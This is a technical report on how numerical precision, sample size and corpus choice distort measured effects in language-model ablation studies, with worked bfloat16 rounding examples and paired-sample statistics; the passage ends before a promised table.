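# Numerical precision, sample size and corpus choice as confounds in language-model ablation studies

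## What an ablation study measures

In an ablation study of a language model, researchers remove a component of a trained model, or overwrite its output, and record how the model's predictions change. The component can be as small as one neuron or as large as a whole layer. The aim is usually to find out what the component contributes to prediction, or whether the model could do without it. The term comes from medicine and biology, where it means the destruction of tissue. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the procedure to a genetic knockout.

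In machine learning, "ablation" can also mean retraining a system without one design feature and comparing the two trained systems. In this report, it always means intervening on a model that has already been trained. The difference matters when effects are small, because two training runs of the same design can end at slightly different losses. Olsson and colleagues raise this point about an earlier experiment in which models retrained on text containing only nouns seemed to reach a lower loss. The improvement was small, and run-to-run variation made it hard to interpret. Ablating a trained model avoids that problem because both measurements use the same weights.

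An ablation study often measures a change in loss of a few thousandths of a unit. Numerical precision, sample size and corpus choice can each shift the result by that much.

### The model and its loss

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position, called the residual stream. An embedding matrix turns each token into the starting value of that vector, and a stack of layers then modifies it. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both take the current stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer,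 an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

This picture of components that add into a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Those components are what one can ablate. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count each head and each MLP as one unit, which gives 234 units in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, both small models by current standards.

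Because the components' outputs add up, deleting one changes the input of every later component, and the measured effect includes any resulting changes in what those components do. Olsson and colleagues exclude some of these changes with a "pattern-preserving" ablation. They run the model once and store its attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier position), then delete one head and run the model again, forcing the other heads to use the stored patterns. Their "full" ablation freezes nothing, so its measured effect also includes changes in later heads' attention patterns.

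The cross-entropy loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats when *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 nats when *p* is 0.01.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Something has to stand where the component's output stood. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $A(x)$ for the component's normal value on input $x$, and $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the model run on $x$ with that value set to $a$ and everything else left to run as usual. The three common operators differ in the choice of $a$:

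$$\text{zero: } a = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')] \qquad \text{resample: } a = A(X')$$

where $X'$ is another input, drawn independently of $x$. In all three cases $a$ carries no information about the text that the model is reading.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In these terms, resample ablation keeps the mean and replaces the variation with that of another text. Researchers often resample by shifting activations between texts in a batch. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for example, each text in a batch of 25 receives another's activations.

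None of the three operators removes a component neutrally. Later layers were trained with the component's usual output and may never have received a vector of zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is considered the more aggressive choice, and in its experiments, maintaining performance under zero ablation required keeping more components. By contrast, the mean ablations tried for *Thinking Sparks!* often showed little difference between groups of heads. The size of an ablation effect therefore depends on the operator and, for two of the operators, on the text that supplied the replacement.

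Testing every attention head separately takes one evaluation per head, so the total is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early case in which Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT across several tasks and found that most contributed very little. Small effects are so common in this literature partly because a model has many components, and the effect of removing any one of them is usually close to zero.

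### The loss difference, on four tokens

Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on token $t$. The intact and the ablated model both run over the same $N$ tokens, and the ablation effect is the average difference:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\ell_t^{\text{ablated}} - \ell_t^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

A positive value means that the component helps. A negative value means that the model predicted this text better without it.

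Other papers subtract in the opposite order. *Thinking Sparks!* subtracts the ablated model's benchmark score from the intact model's, and because higher scores are better, a positive number still means that the heads helped. The choice of what to score the output against matters more. Li and Janson mainly measure how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's, so the intact model is perfect by definition and no ablation can have a negative effect. Negative effects are possible when the output is scored against the actual next token, an alternative that they mention and that the formula above uses.

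*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that continue a series, turning "first" into "second" or "Monday" into "Tuesday". Suppose someone ablates such a head while the model reads about a second round of talks, and the next four tokens are "third round of talks".

| Next token | Intact loss | Ablated loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| third | 1.202 | 1.314 | +0.112 |
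| round | 2.350 | 2.291 | −0.059 |
| of | 0.816 | 0.803 | −0.013 |
| talks | 3.117 | 3.081 | −0.036 |
| Mean | 1.87125 | 1.87225 | +0.001 |

The head helps considerably in predicting "third" and slightly hurts prediction of the other three tokens. The mean absolute difference is 0.055 nats, but the mean signed difference is only 0.001 nats. A tiny mean ablation effect can therefore come from a component that does almost nothing or from one whose help and harm cancel on this text, and the mean alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

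Gould and colleagues avoid the cancellation by examining individual positions. They ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 stretches of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, replaced the output of one head by its mean over the same batch, and selected the positions where the loss rose. Continuing a series accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss at those positions. This is good evidence of what the head is useful for, but little evidence of its net value, because the selection leaves out every position where the head increased the loss.

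Both runs must use the same text because loss varies far more between tokens than it changes when any single component is ablated. In the table, the intact losses range from about 0.8 to 3.1 nats. If the intact model were scored on only the first two tokens and the ablated model on only the last two, the mean losses would be 1.776 and 1.942 nats. The apparent effect would be +0.166 nats, 166 times the paired result, and almost all of it would come from the difference in tokens. Olsson and colleagues accordingly ran all their models and training snapshots on one fixed set of 10,000 examples, each 512 tokens long. For each head, they subtracted the intact model's loss on each token from the ablated model's. Keeping these per-token differences, and not only the two averages, also makes it possible to estimate uncertainty later.

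Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss. If perplexity changes by a fraction $r$, the loss changes by $\ln(1+r)$, which is close to $r$ when $r$ is small. A 1% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.01 nats in the loss.

The measured change in loss can be very small. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted a linear map to imitate an MLP and trained a gate to choose between the map and the real MLP at each position. The map's output still depends on the input, so this is a milder intervention than the three operators above, but the losses are compared in the same way. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Medium, perplexity fell by 0.06%, which is a change in loss of ln(0.9994), or about −0.0006 nats per token. Over the 12,000 tokens evaluated, the improvement totals roughly 7 nats, about the loss on a single token to which the model assigned a probability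 of 1 in 1,300.

Some ablation effects are too large for rounding to be a plausible cause. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaces the outputs of whole communities of heads with their means. One of these ablations raises the loss by 4.8 nats per token on natural text, which multiplies perplexity by more than a hundred.

The effect also depends on which loss one averages, even when the text and operator stay the same. Olsson and colleagues score in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In their small attention-only models, ablating most heads other than induction heads (heads that continue a repeated sequence) appeared to improve this score. They suspect that the damaged model is worse at predicting without the earlier context, so the context can help it more. A plain average over all tokens is less likely to make such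 damage look like an improvement, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures token loss on 10,000 documents of educational web text alongside its few-shot scores.

### Four quantities behind one number

Suppose a paper states that ablating some head raises the loss by 0.001 nats. That sentence could refer to four different quantities.

The *computed effect* is the number the program prints after the hardware has rounded intermediate results in every layer. The *exact effect* is what the same formula would give without rounding, on the same tokens and with the same replacement value. Nobody can observe it directly, but a run in a 32-bit number format comes much closer to it than a run in a 16-bit one. The *population effect* is the average over all text of the kind sampled, such as English Wikipedia. Li and Janson define their version of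 the effect this way, as an expectation over a distribution of inputs. The *other-text effect* is the same average over a different kind of text, such as fiction or computer code.

The distance from the first to the last is a sum of three gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{computed}} - \Delta_{\text{other}} = (\Delta_{\text{computed}} - \Delta_{\text{exact}}) + (\Delta_{\text{exact}} - \Delta_{\text{population}}) + (\Delta_{\text{population}} - \Delta_{\text{other}})$$

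Numerical precision produces the first gap, sample size the second and corpus choice the third.

In the constructed example, rounding every loss in the table to two decimals changes the average effect to −0.0025 nats, so a head that helped appears to hurt. (Real rounding happens inside the network as well as at the end.) At full precision, if the sample had missed the first token, which is the only ordinal word, the other three would average −0.036 nats. The positive effect would probably be larger in a corpus of numbered lists, where the next item in a series comes up constantly, than in a novel. Corpus choice differs from the other two confounds because both population effects can be correct, and a mistake arises only when someone reports one as the other.

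These problems also need different remedies. Using a longer text does not remove a rounding error that is consistently biased in one direction, and using 32-bit arithmetic does not make a sample of four tokens representative.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, handle precision, sample size and corpus choice more carefully than most. They zero attention heads in Pythia-410M while the model reads prompts made of repeated letters, and they measure the difference between two answer logits rather than the loss. They do not pool their 16-bit and 32-bit runs. In three of their four letter orderings, each letter count allows only one prompt, so repeating the run adds no information about other prompts, and they report a point value without a confidence interval. They also selected eight heads using only letter prompts and ablated them on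 a task in ordinary English. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer. Because the outcome measure changed along with the text, this result shows that the heads matter in both settings, but not that the effect is the same size.

Balogh found that the average effect of an ablation on a token type can change sign from one set of Wikipedia articles to another. When a linear map replaced the MLP at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, 221 token types lost more than 0.05 nats on average. Of these, 149 also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, where the average was negative for 40 of them.

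The 0.06% improvement at layer 6 (−0.0006 nats) is an effect computed on 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Balogh takes results like it, found at 4 of 23 layers, to suggest that the MLPs there systematically overfit. That claim goes beyond the sample, at least to a population effect and probably to more than one kind of text.

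## How bfloat16 rounding enters a loss difference

Most rounding errors are harmless on their own, but they matter here because an ablation effect is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Subtraction removes the leading digits that the two numbers share and leaves their errors, a problem numerical analysts call cancellation. In 16-bit arithmetic, these errors can be as large as the difference itself.

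### Number formats and spacing

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent *e* and a binary fraction *f*, and its value is ±1.*f* × 2^*e*. The bf16 format has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits (Qiu and Yao, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, 2025). The fp32 format has the same number of sign and exponent bits, but 23 fraction bits. Neither format stores the leading 1, so bf16 has 8 significant binary digits and fp32 has 24. They have the same range because they have the same number of exponent bits, which is why bf16 is popular for training. The older 16-bit format, fp16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), bf16 rounding errors are about eight times larger than those of fp16 when the values fit in fp16's narrower range.

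Between 2^*e* and 2^(*e*+1), neighbouring numbers are a fixed distance apart:

$$\text{bf16 spacing} = 2^{e-7} \qquad\qquad \text{fp32 spacing} = 2^{e-23}$$

| Value | *e* | bf16 spacing | fp32 spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a typical loss) | 1 | 0.015625 | 0.00000024 |
| 20 (a typical logit) | 4 | 0.125 | 0.0000019 |
| 1,061 (a logit in Pythia-70M) | 10 | 8 | 0.00012 |

Rounding to the nearest representable number gives an error of at most half the gap between adjacent representable numbers. In bf16, this is at most about 0.4% of the value. An ablation effect is an absolute difference in loss, so the absolute size of the error matters, and for a loss near 3 nats it can reach 0.0078 nats.

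### Rounding the averaged loss

The last step is the easiest to follow. Suppose a program computes both mean losses exactly and then stores each in bf16 (constructed numbers):

| | Intact | Ablated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.2000 | 3.2020 | +0.0020 |
| Stored in bf16 | 3.203125 | 3.203125 | 0 |
| Exact | 3.2105 | 3.2115 | +0.0010 |
| Stored in bf16 | 3.203125 | 3.218750 | +0.015625 |

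In the first pair, rounding removes an effect of 0.002 nats. The second pair has an effect half as large, but its two losses lie on opposite sides of 3.2109, the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 numbers, so the stored effect is nearly 16 times the true one.

Rounding at this step cannot make a helpful component look harmful, because it preserves order. If one number is larger than another, its rounded value is larger or equal, so the stored effect has the right sign or is zero. The sign can reverse only if the two runs already contain different errors before this step.

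Adding up the token losses in bf16 causes more error than rounding their mean. If every token had a loss of exactly 3, the running total would stop at 1,024. Adding another 3 gives 1,027, which rounds back to 1,024 because the next bf16 number is 1,032. Standard software usually avoids this. For example, PyTorch's autocast mode, which runs matrix products in 16 bits, keeps means and sums in fp32. But computing the mean in fp32 doesn't remove errors already in the token losses.

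### From the weights to the logits

Rounding the stored weights happens once, before the model processes any text, and produces a slightly different model. The intact and ablated runs both use this model. If all later arithmetic were exact, the difference between their losses would be the correct ablation effect for the rounded weights, though it might differ slightly from the effect for the original weights.

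The arithmetic adds new errors at each position. Each output of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. A GPU typically adds the terms in fp32 and rounds the finished sum to bf16, and this rounding can shift each output by up to half the gap between adjacent bf16 values.

If the residual stream is also in bf16, the sum is rounded again each time a component adds its output. The size of this error depends on the value already in the stream. Suppose one coordinate holds 20 and an attention head adds 0.05 (constructed numbers). The spacing between bf16 values near 20 is 0.125, so the sum rounds back to 20 and the head's contribution to that coordinate is lost. If an earlier component supplied most of the 20 and ablating it leaves 3, the spacing is about 0.0156, so the sum rounds to about 3.047 and most of the head's 0.05 is kept. Rounding at this coordinate is therefore finer in the ablated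 run than in the intact run, even though both use the same format.

Cancellation inside the network can make such errors much larger. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote transformers using other elementary operations, in one case replacing each product *ab* with the algebraically equal ½[(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²]. They tested this replacement in a small image model, on the step where attention averages its value vectors. When they summed the squares separately and rounded each large total before subtracting, the result was off by 57% on average. Subtracting the close pairs of squares before summing reduced the error to 14%. Ordinary attention does not compute products from squares, but the experiment shows that the order of operations can matter a lot in bf16 when large numbers cancel.

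### Logits, softmax and exact ties

The loss on a token depends on the logits $z_v$ through

$$\ell = \ln\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_y$$

where $y$ is the token that actually came next. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Rounding errors do not cancel in this way, because each logit has its own. If $\varepsilon_v$ is the error in logit $v$ and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$, the loss changes by approximately $\sum_v p_v\varepsilon_v - \varepsilon_y$.

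Logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart in bf16, so two tokens with logits of 20.04 and 19.96 both round to 20. If they were the only candidates, the first token's computed probability would be 50% instead of 52%. The loss would be 0.04 nats too high if the first token is correct and 0.04 nats too low if the second is.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often the two leading tokens tie in this way, across 19 open models and several kinds of text. The bf16 logits lay on a grid with a spacing of 0.0625 to 0.25. Exact ties occurred on 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. When Felicio perturbed the models only slightly, these ties accounted for most of the changes in the top token. An ablation study that counts changed top tokens or measures accuracy can therefore include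 many cases in which bf16 rounding had already erased the difference between the two leading logits.

The ties also ruined an estimate of how many tokens are close to changing, which relied on the density of near-zero gaps between the top two logits. In bf16, each gap is either exactly zero or at least one grid step, and the extrapolated density was negative for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text. Felicio therefore used an fp32 output layer for every analysis of these gaps.

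The output layer, or unembedding, seems particularly sensitive to rounding. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bf16 with fp16 on 100 school mathematics problems and traces changes in the chosen token to this layer. The vulnerable tokens tend to be those that rank first only in later layers. When the output layer is applied to the residual stream at layer 20, the bf16 model already ranks its final choice first in 90.2% of cases where the two formats agree, but in only 39.0% of cases where they disagree.

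### The Pythia-70M case

Usually the errors in individual logits are a fraction of a nat. Pythia-70M, a small language model from a family that is common in interpretability research, is a much more extreme case. Salishev and colleagues measured its loss on about 253,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles:

| Weights | Arithmetic | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 4.55 |
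| bf16 | fp32 | 4.56 |
| bf16 | bf16, under autocast | 6.68 |

Rounding the weights costs 0.01 nats. Doing the arithmetic in bf16 as well costs another 2.12.

The main cause is a large offset that all the logits share. Their median is 1,061, while the top two differ by a median of only 0.73. In exact arithmetic, softmax would remove the offset. But bf16 has no numbers between 1,056 and 1,064, so rounding removes most of the differences between tokens before softmax is applied. Two logits 0.73 apart usually become equal. If they lie on either side of 1,060, they end up 8 apart, and one token becomes about 3,000 times as probable as the other. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 nats of the increase to the output layer and the other 0.4 to attention.

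A component that contributes to this offset could easily get the wrong sign in an ablation study. Suppose that ablating it removes the offset and truly raises the loss by 0.30 nats (a constructed case, since Salishev and colleagues did not trace the offset to a component). If the remaining logits are small enough for rounding to be negligible, and the error in attention also disappears, the results are:

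| | Exact loss | Loss in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.55 | 6.68 |
| Ablated | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Effect | +0.30 | −1.83 |

The component helps, but in bf16 removing it appears to lower the loss by 1.8 nats. With only the output-layer error gone, the apparent improvement is still about 1.4 nats because the attention error remains. Computing the averages in fp32 would not fix this, because the large error is already in the intact model's token losses.

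Rounding would probably distort the loss difference much less in an ablation that left the offset alone, since both runs would share most of the 2.1-nat error. Salishev and colleagues provide some evidence for this in the same measurements, where they also ran a rewritten Pythia-70M that is mathematically equivalent to the original. Both versions had a loss of 4.550 in fp32, while in bf16 the original had a loss of 6.681 and the rewritten version 6.680. The shared error cancelled almost completely, but a difference of about 0.001 nats remained. An ablation effect of that size in this set-up would be no larger than the rounding noise.

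Pythia-70M is not typical. In the same experiments, bf16 changed the small image model's accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points. The measurements do not cover larger Pythia models, such as the 410M and 1.4B versions that Li et al. and Gould et al. used for their ablations. Checking a model's logits for a large shared offset takes one forward pass.

### Batch size, GPU type and GPU count

The result of a bf16 computation also depends on how the hardware organises it, because the order of additions can change a rounded sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0078 in bf16. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

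GPUs split long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. The batch size affects how the software divides a matrix product into blocks, which affects the order of the additions. Another type of GPU may use different blocks, and splitting a model over several GPUs adds a step to combine their partial sums. These differences don't come from random numbers, so fixing the random seed does not prevent them.

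Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models always chose the most probable next token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, gave answers that differed between set-ups on more than 90% of a set of mathematics problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. On a test of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

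These figures overstate the problem for an ablation study. When a model writes its own text, one changed token alters everything that follows. An ablation study usually scores a fixed text, so a better guide is how much the probabilities vary before two answers diverge, while the preceding tokens are still identical. Here too, Yuan and colleagues found much more variation in bf16 than in fp32. In one example, the probability of "know" was 49.75% in one set-up and 46.64% in another. If "know" were the correct token, its loss would differ by 0.065 nats between the two set-ups, with no change to the model or the text.

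Bf16 logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, and the probabilities in this example reflect that spacing. In the first set-up, "have" had a probability of 43.91%, which puts its logit exactly one step below that of "know". In the second, the two words were practically tied, at 46.65% and 46.64%. A slightly different order of addition seems to have moved the gap between their logits by one step.

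An ablation study can introduce such a difference by accident. If the ablated run needs more memory and the experimenter halves its batch size, the two runs add numbers in different orders. Padding short texts to a common length can have a similar effect. Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, the documentation of a tool that computes gradients for individual examples, warns that a text's gradients can change with the other texts in its batch, and attributes this to optimised attention code.

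Changing the attention code can matter even more. Fused attention, the fast version, keeps its intermediate values in fp32 and never rounds the attention matrix. Researchers who edit attention patterns often have to switch to the slower "eager" version, which computes the matrix explicitly. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports that the two versions agree to within 0.0001 on every logit in fp32. In bf16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the top token changed on 8.0% of prompts. An intact run with fused attention and an ablated run with eager attention would therefore differ even if the ablation did nothing.

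No single way of running a model in bf16 is the correct one. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares four bf16 paths through the same model with an fp32 copy, over 5,380 positions. The path used as the bf16 reference gave a different top token from fp32 at 34 positions, and the other three differed from fp32 at 24, 25 and 29.

Code that always adds in the same order removes the dependence on batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes such batch-invariant code, which slows matrix products by about 20% and can still give different results on different types of GPU. The code makes a bf16 result repeatable, but not more accurate. Pythia-70M's loss of 6.68 nats repeated exactly from run to run.

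Using fp32 arithmetic addresses both problems. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each one to fp32 just before use. This took 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The Pythia-70M measurements also support this approach, since almost all of the error there came from the arithmetic rather than the stored weights.

The slowdown from using full fp32 depends on the model. In Bergson's timings, full fp32 took 13% longer than bf16 for Pythia-160M and 190% longer for OLMo-2-1B. Switching on the TF32 setting cut the OLMo-2-1B figure to 13%. However, TF32 rounds the inputs of each matrix product to 11 significant bits, so a run labelled "fp32" that uses it is not a full fp32 reference.

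### Random and systematic error

Whether a longer text helps depends on how the errors behave from token to token. Let $b$ be the average rounding error in a run's token losses, and $\eta_t$ the remaining error on token $t$, which averages zero. The error in the ablation effect is then

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{computed}} - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{exact}} = (b^{\text{ablated}} - b^{\text{intact}}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\eta_t^{\text{ablated}} - \eta_t^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

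If the errors on different tokens are roughly independent, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The first term does not depend on the text's length, so beyond some number of tokens it is the larger of the two.

Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 values are 0.0156 apart. Rounding each token's loss in this range separately gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 nats, or 0.0064 for the difference between two runs. Averaging over 10,000 tokens reduces this to about 0.00006. If the program rounds only the two mean losses, each can be off by up to 0.0078 nats, regardless of how many tokens were averaged.

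Even errors that are random in the logits can produce a systematic error in the loss. The function $\ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$ curves upwards, so raising a logit by some amount adds slightly more to it than lowering the logit by the same amount takes away. For small independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\Big(1-\sum_v p_v^2\Big)$$

which is always less than $\sigma^2/2$. Rounding to a grid with spacing $s$ gives a variance of about $s^2/12$. The average loss therefore rises by up to 0.0007 nats for logits between 16 and 32, and by up to 0.0026 for logits between 32 and 64. If an ablation leaves the size of the logits unchanged, this bias largely cancels. An ablation that moves them from the lower range to the upper one could add nearly 0.002 nats of apparent harm from rounding alone. That is about three times the size of the 0.0006-nat improvement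 that Balogh measured in GPT-2 Medium.

Attention can introduce a different kind of bias, which Qiu and Yao found while investigating why a 12-layer GPT-2 model failed during training in bf16. Before applying the exponential function, attention code subtracts the largest score in each row, so the highest-scoring position gets a provisional weight of exactly 1. When several positions share the top score, their values enter the sum at full size. In the cases Qiu and Yao examined, most of these values were negative.

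The sum of two such bf16 numbers can need one more binary digit than the format has. If that digit is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Alone, such sums would round up about as often as down, but positions with small weights have already added a little to the total, which always pushes it just past the halfway point in the same direction. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399, the halfway point is −4.70313 and the stored value is −4.71875. If the extra digit is 0, the rounding error has the opposite sign but is usually much smaller, so the errors do not cancel out.

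Computing this one product in fp32 stopped the training failure, as did changing the softmax to keep every provisional weight below 1. This is strong evidence for the cause of that failure, but a small bias can build up over thousands of training updates, whereas an ablation study only runs the finished model forward. Qiu and Yao did not measure how much the bias changes a finished model's loss.

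They found that the rounding bias was concentrated in a few places, since using high precision for six heads in the second layer was enough to make training stable. The measured effect of zeroing one of those heads would include the removal of both its output and its rounding bias, however many tokens the study used.

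## How many tokens a small effect needs

Even without rounding error, the average effect measured in an ablation study would differ slightly from one sample of text to another. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. It depends on the number of tokens and on how much the effect differs from token to token.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Let $d_t = \ell_t^{\text{ablated}} - \ell_t^{\text{intact}}$ be the paired difference on token $t$, and let $\sigma_d^2$ be its variance over all text of the kind sampled. If the tokens are independent, the sum of $N$ differences has variance $N\sigma_d^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, so the standard error of the mean is

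$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(d_t - \hat{\Delta})^2$$

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tokens. Tokens from the same document are not independent, which usually makes the true standard error larger, so the figures in this section are closer to a best case.

In the constructed example of the successor head, the four differences average +0.001 nats with a standard error of 0.038. Treating the intact and ablated losses as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.73, which is 19 times larger. The reason is that an unexpected word has a high loss in both runs, and subtraction removes what the two losses share:

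$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_{\text{intact}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ablated}}^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\ell^{\text{intact}}, \ell^{\text{ablated}})$$

If the two runs have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, because they give a more precise answer without new data.

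The documentation of *llama-perplexity*, a program for evaluating language models, compares a model with a version whose weights have been compressed. Compression is not ablation, but the same arithmetic applies. The perplexity is 6.232 ± 0.038 for the original and 6.407 ± 0.039 for the compressed version. If these measurements were independent, the difference in loss would have a standard error of about 0.0086 nats. The paired comparison gives a difference of 0.0277 ± 0.0007 nats. An unpaired comparison would need roughly 146 times as many tokens to be equally precise.

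Using different texts for the two runs would be even worse. In Balogh's experiments, the unmodified GPT-2 Medium has a perplexity of 34.8 in one setup and 27.17 in another. That is a difference of 0.25 nats in the loss, about 400 times the 0.0006-nat improvement at layer 6.

A common shortcut for planning a paired study gives only half the required sample size. It multiplies the per-group sample size for an unpaired comparison by $1-\rho$, which loses the 2 in $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% requires 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 514. Three of the five formulas and tools tested in that paper return a number that can easily lead to this mistake. Calculating the sample size directly from $s_d$ avoids it.

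### A few tokens can decide the mean

For most ablations, the difference is close to zero on most tokens and large on a few. When Balogh replaced the layer-12 MLP in GPT-2 Medium with a linear map at every position, the median difference was 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile was 0.45 nats.

Loss rises by at least 0.45 nats on each of the top 5% of tokens, so they contribute at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 nats to the mean increase. For layers 2 to 15, Balogh reports that full replacement raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, or 0.016 to 0.025 nats. If both figures describe similar text, the top 5% of tokens account for nearly all of the average increase or more than all of it, and the changes on the other 95% roughly cancel out. The standard deviation must be at least about 0.1 nats, since the top 5% alone contribute about 0.05 × 0.45² ≈ 0.01 to the variance.

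Other interventions produce similar tails. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes a model along the directions that its unembedding matrix amplifies least and compares the resulting loss with the loss from random changes of equal length. In all ten models, the median excess loss per document was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats, but the 10th-to-90th percentile range extended to several nats.

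The sign of an effect can also vary from token to token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures the direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, meaning their effects on the logits excluding any response from later layers. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 were harmful on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, were harmful on most tokens but helpful on average, so their average benefit on the tokens they helped must have been larger than their average harm on the others.

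This can make a small sample give the wrong sign for an effect. In a constructed example, an ablation raises the loss by 4 nats on one token in 2,000 and lowers it by an average of 0.001 nats on the rest. The rare tokens add 0.002 nats to the mean, so the population effect is about +0.001 and the component helps. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare tokens. It would then probably show an effect near −0.001, with a small standard error because the sample lacks the large increases that would widen it. A sample of 12,000 contains six rare tokens on average, but three or nine would not be unusual. With three, the estimated effect is about zero, and with nine it is about +0.002.

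Trimming the extreme tokens or reporting the median would give a steadier number, but that number would no longer be the change in mean loss. In Balogh's layer-12 case, the median is several times smaller than the mean.

### Balogh's small perplexity gains

Balogh reports four notable cases in which the gated linear map did better than the full MLP. The improvements in perplexity ranged from 0.06% to 0.25%, and Balogh gives no standard error for any of them.

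It is also unclear how many tokens were used to measure the four gains. Balogh describes the held-out evaluation split as 12,000 tokens when explaining the gates. But the description of the data assigns tokens 30,000 to 80,000 of WikiText-103 to evaluation and cross-corpus analysis, and a table with three of the four gains lists the same range. The evaluation could therefore have used 12,000 tokens or as many as 50,000.

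If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a sample of 12,000 tokens gives a standard error of 0.1/√12,000, or about 0.0009 nats. This is larger than the 0.0006-nat effect at layer 6. If the true effect is −0.0006 nats, it is only 0.66 standard errors from zero, and about 26% of samples would show the wrong sign, assuming normally distributed estimates.

To find out how many tokens would be enough, one has to decide what counts as detecting an effect. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability of getting a significant estimate when the effect is real. For an effect of size $|\Delta|$, 80% of estimates are larger than $|\Delta| - 0.84\,\text{SE}$, so 80% power requires $|\Delta| = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}$, or

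$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For an effect of 0.0006 nats and a standard deviation of 0.1, this gives about 218,000 independent tokens. The table repeats the calculation for all four gains at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, treating each reported gain as the true effect. The wrong-sign columns assume 12,000 tokens.

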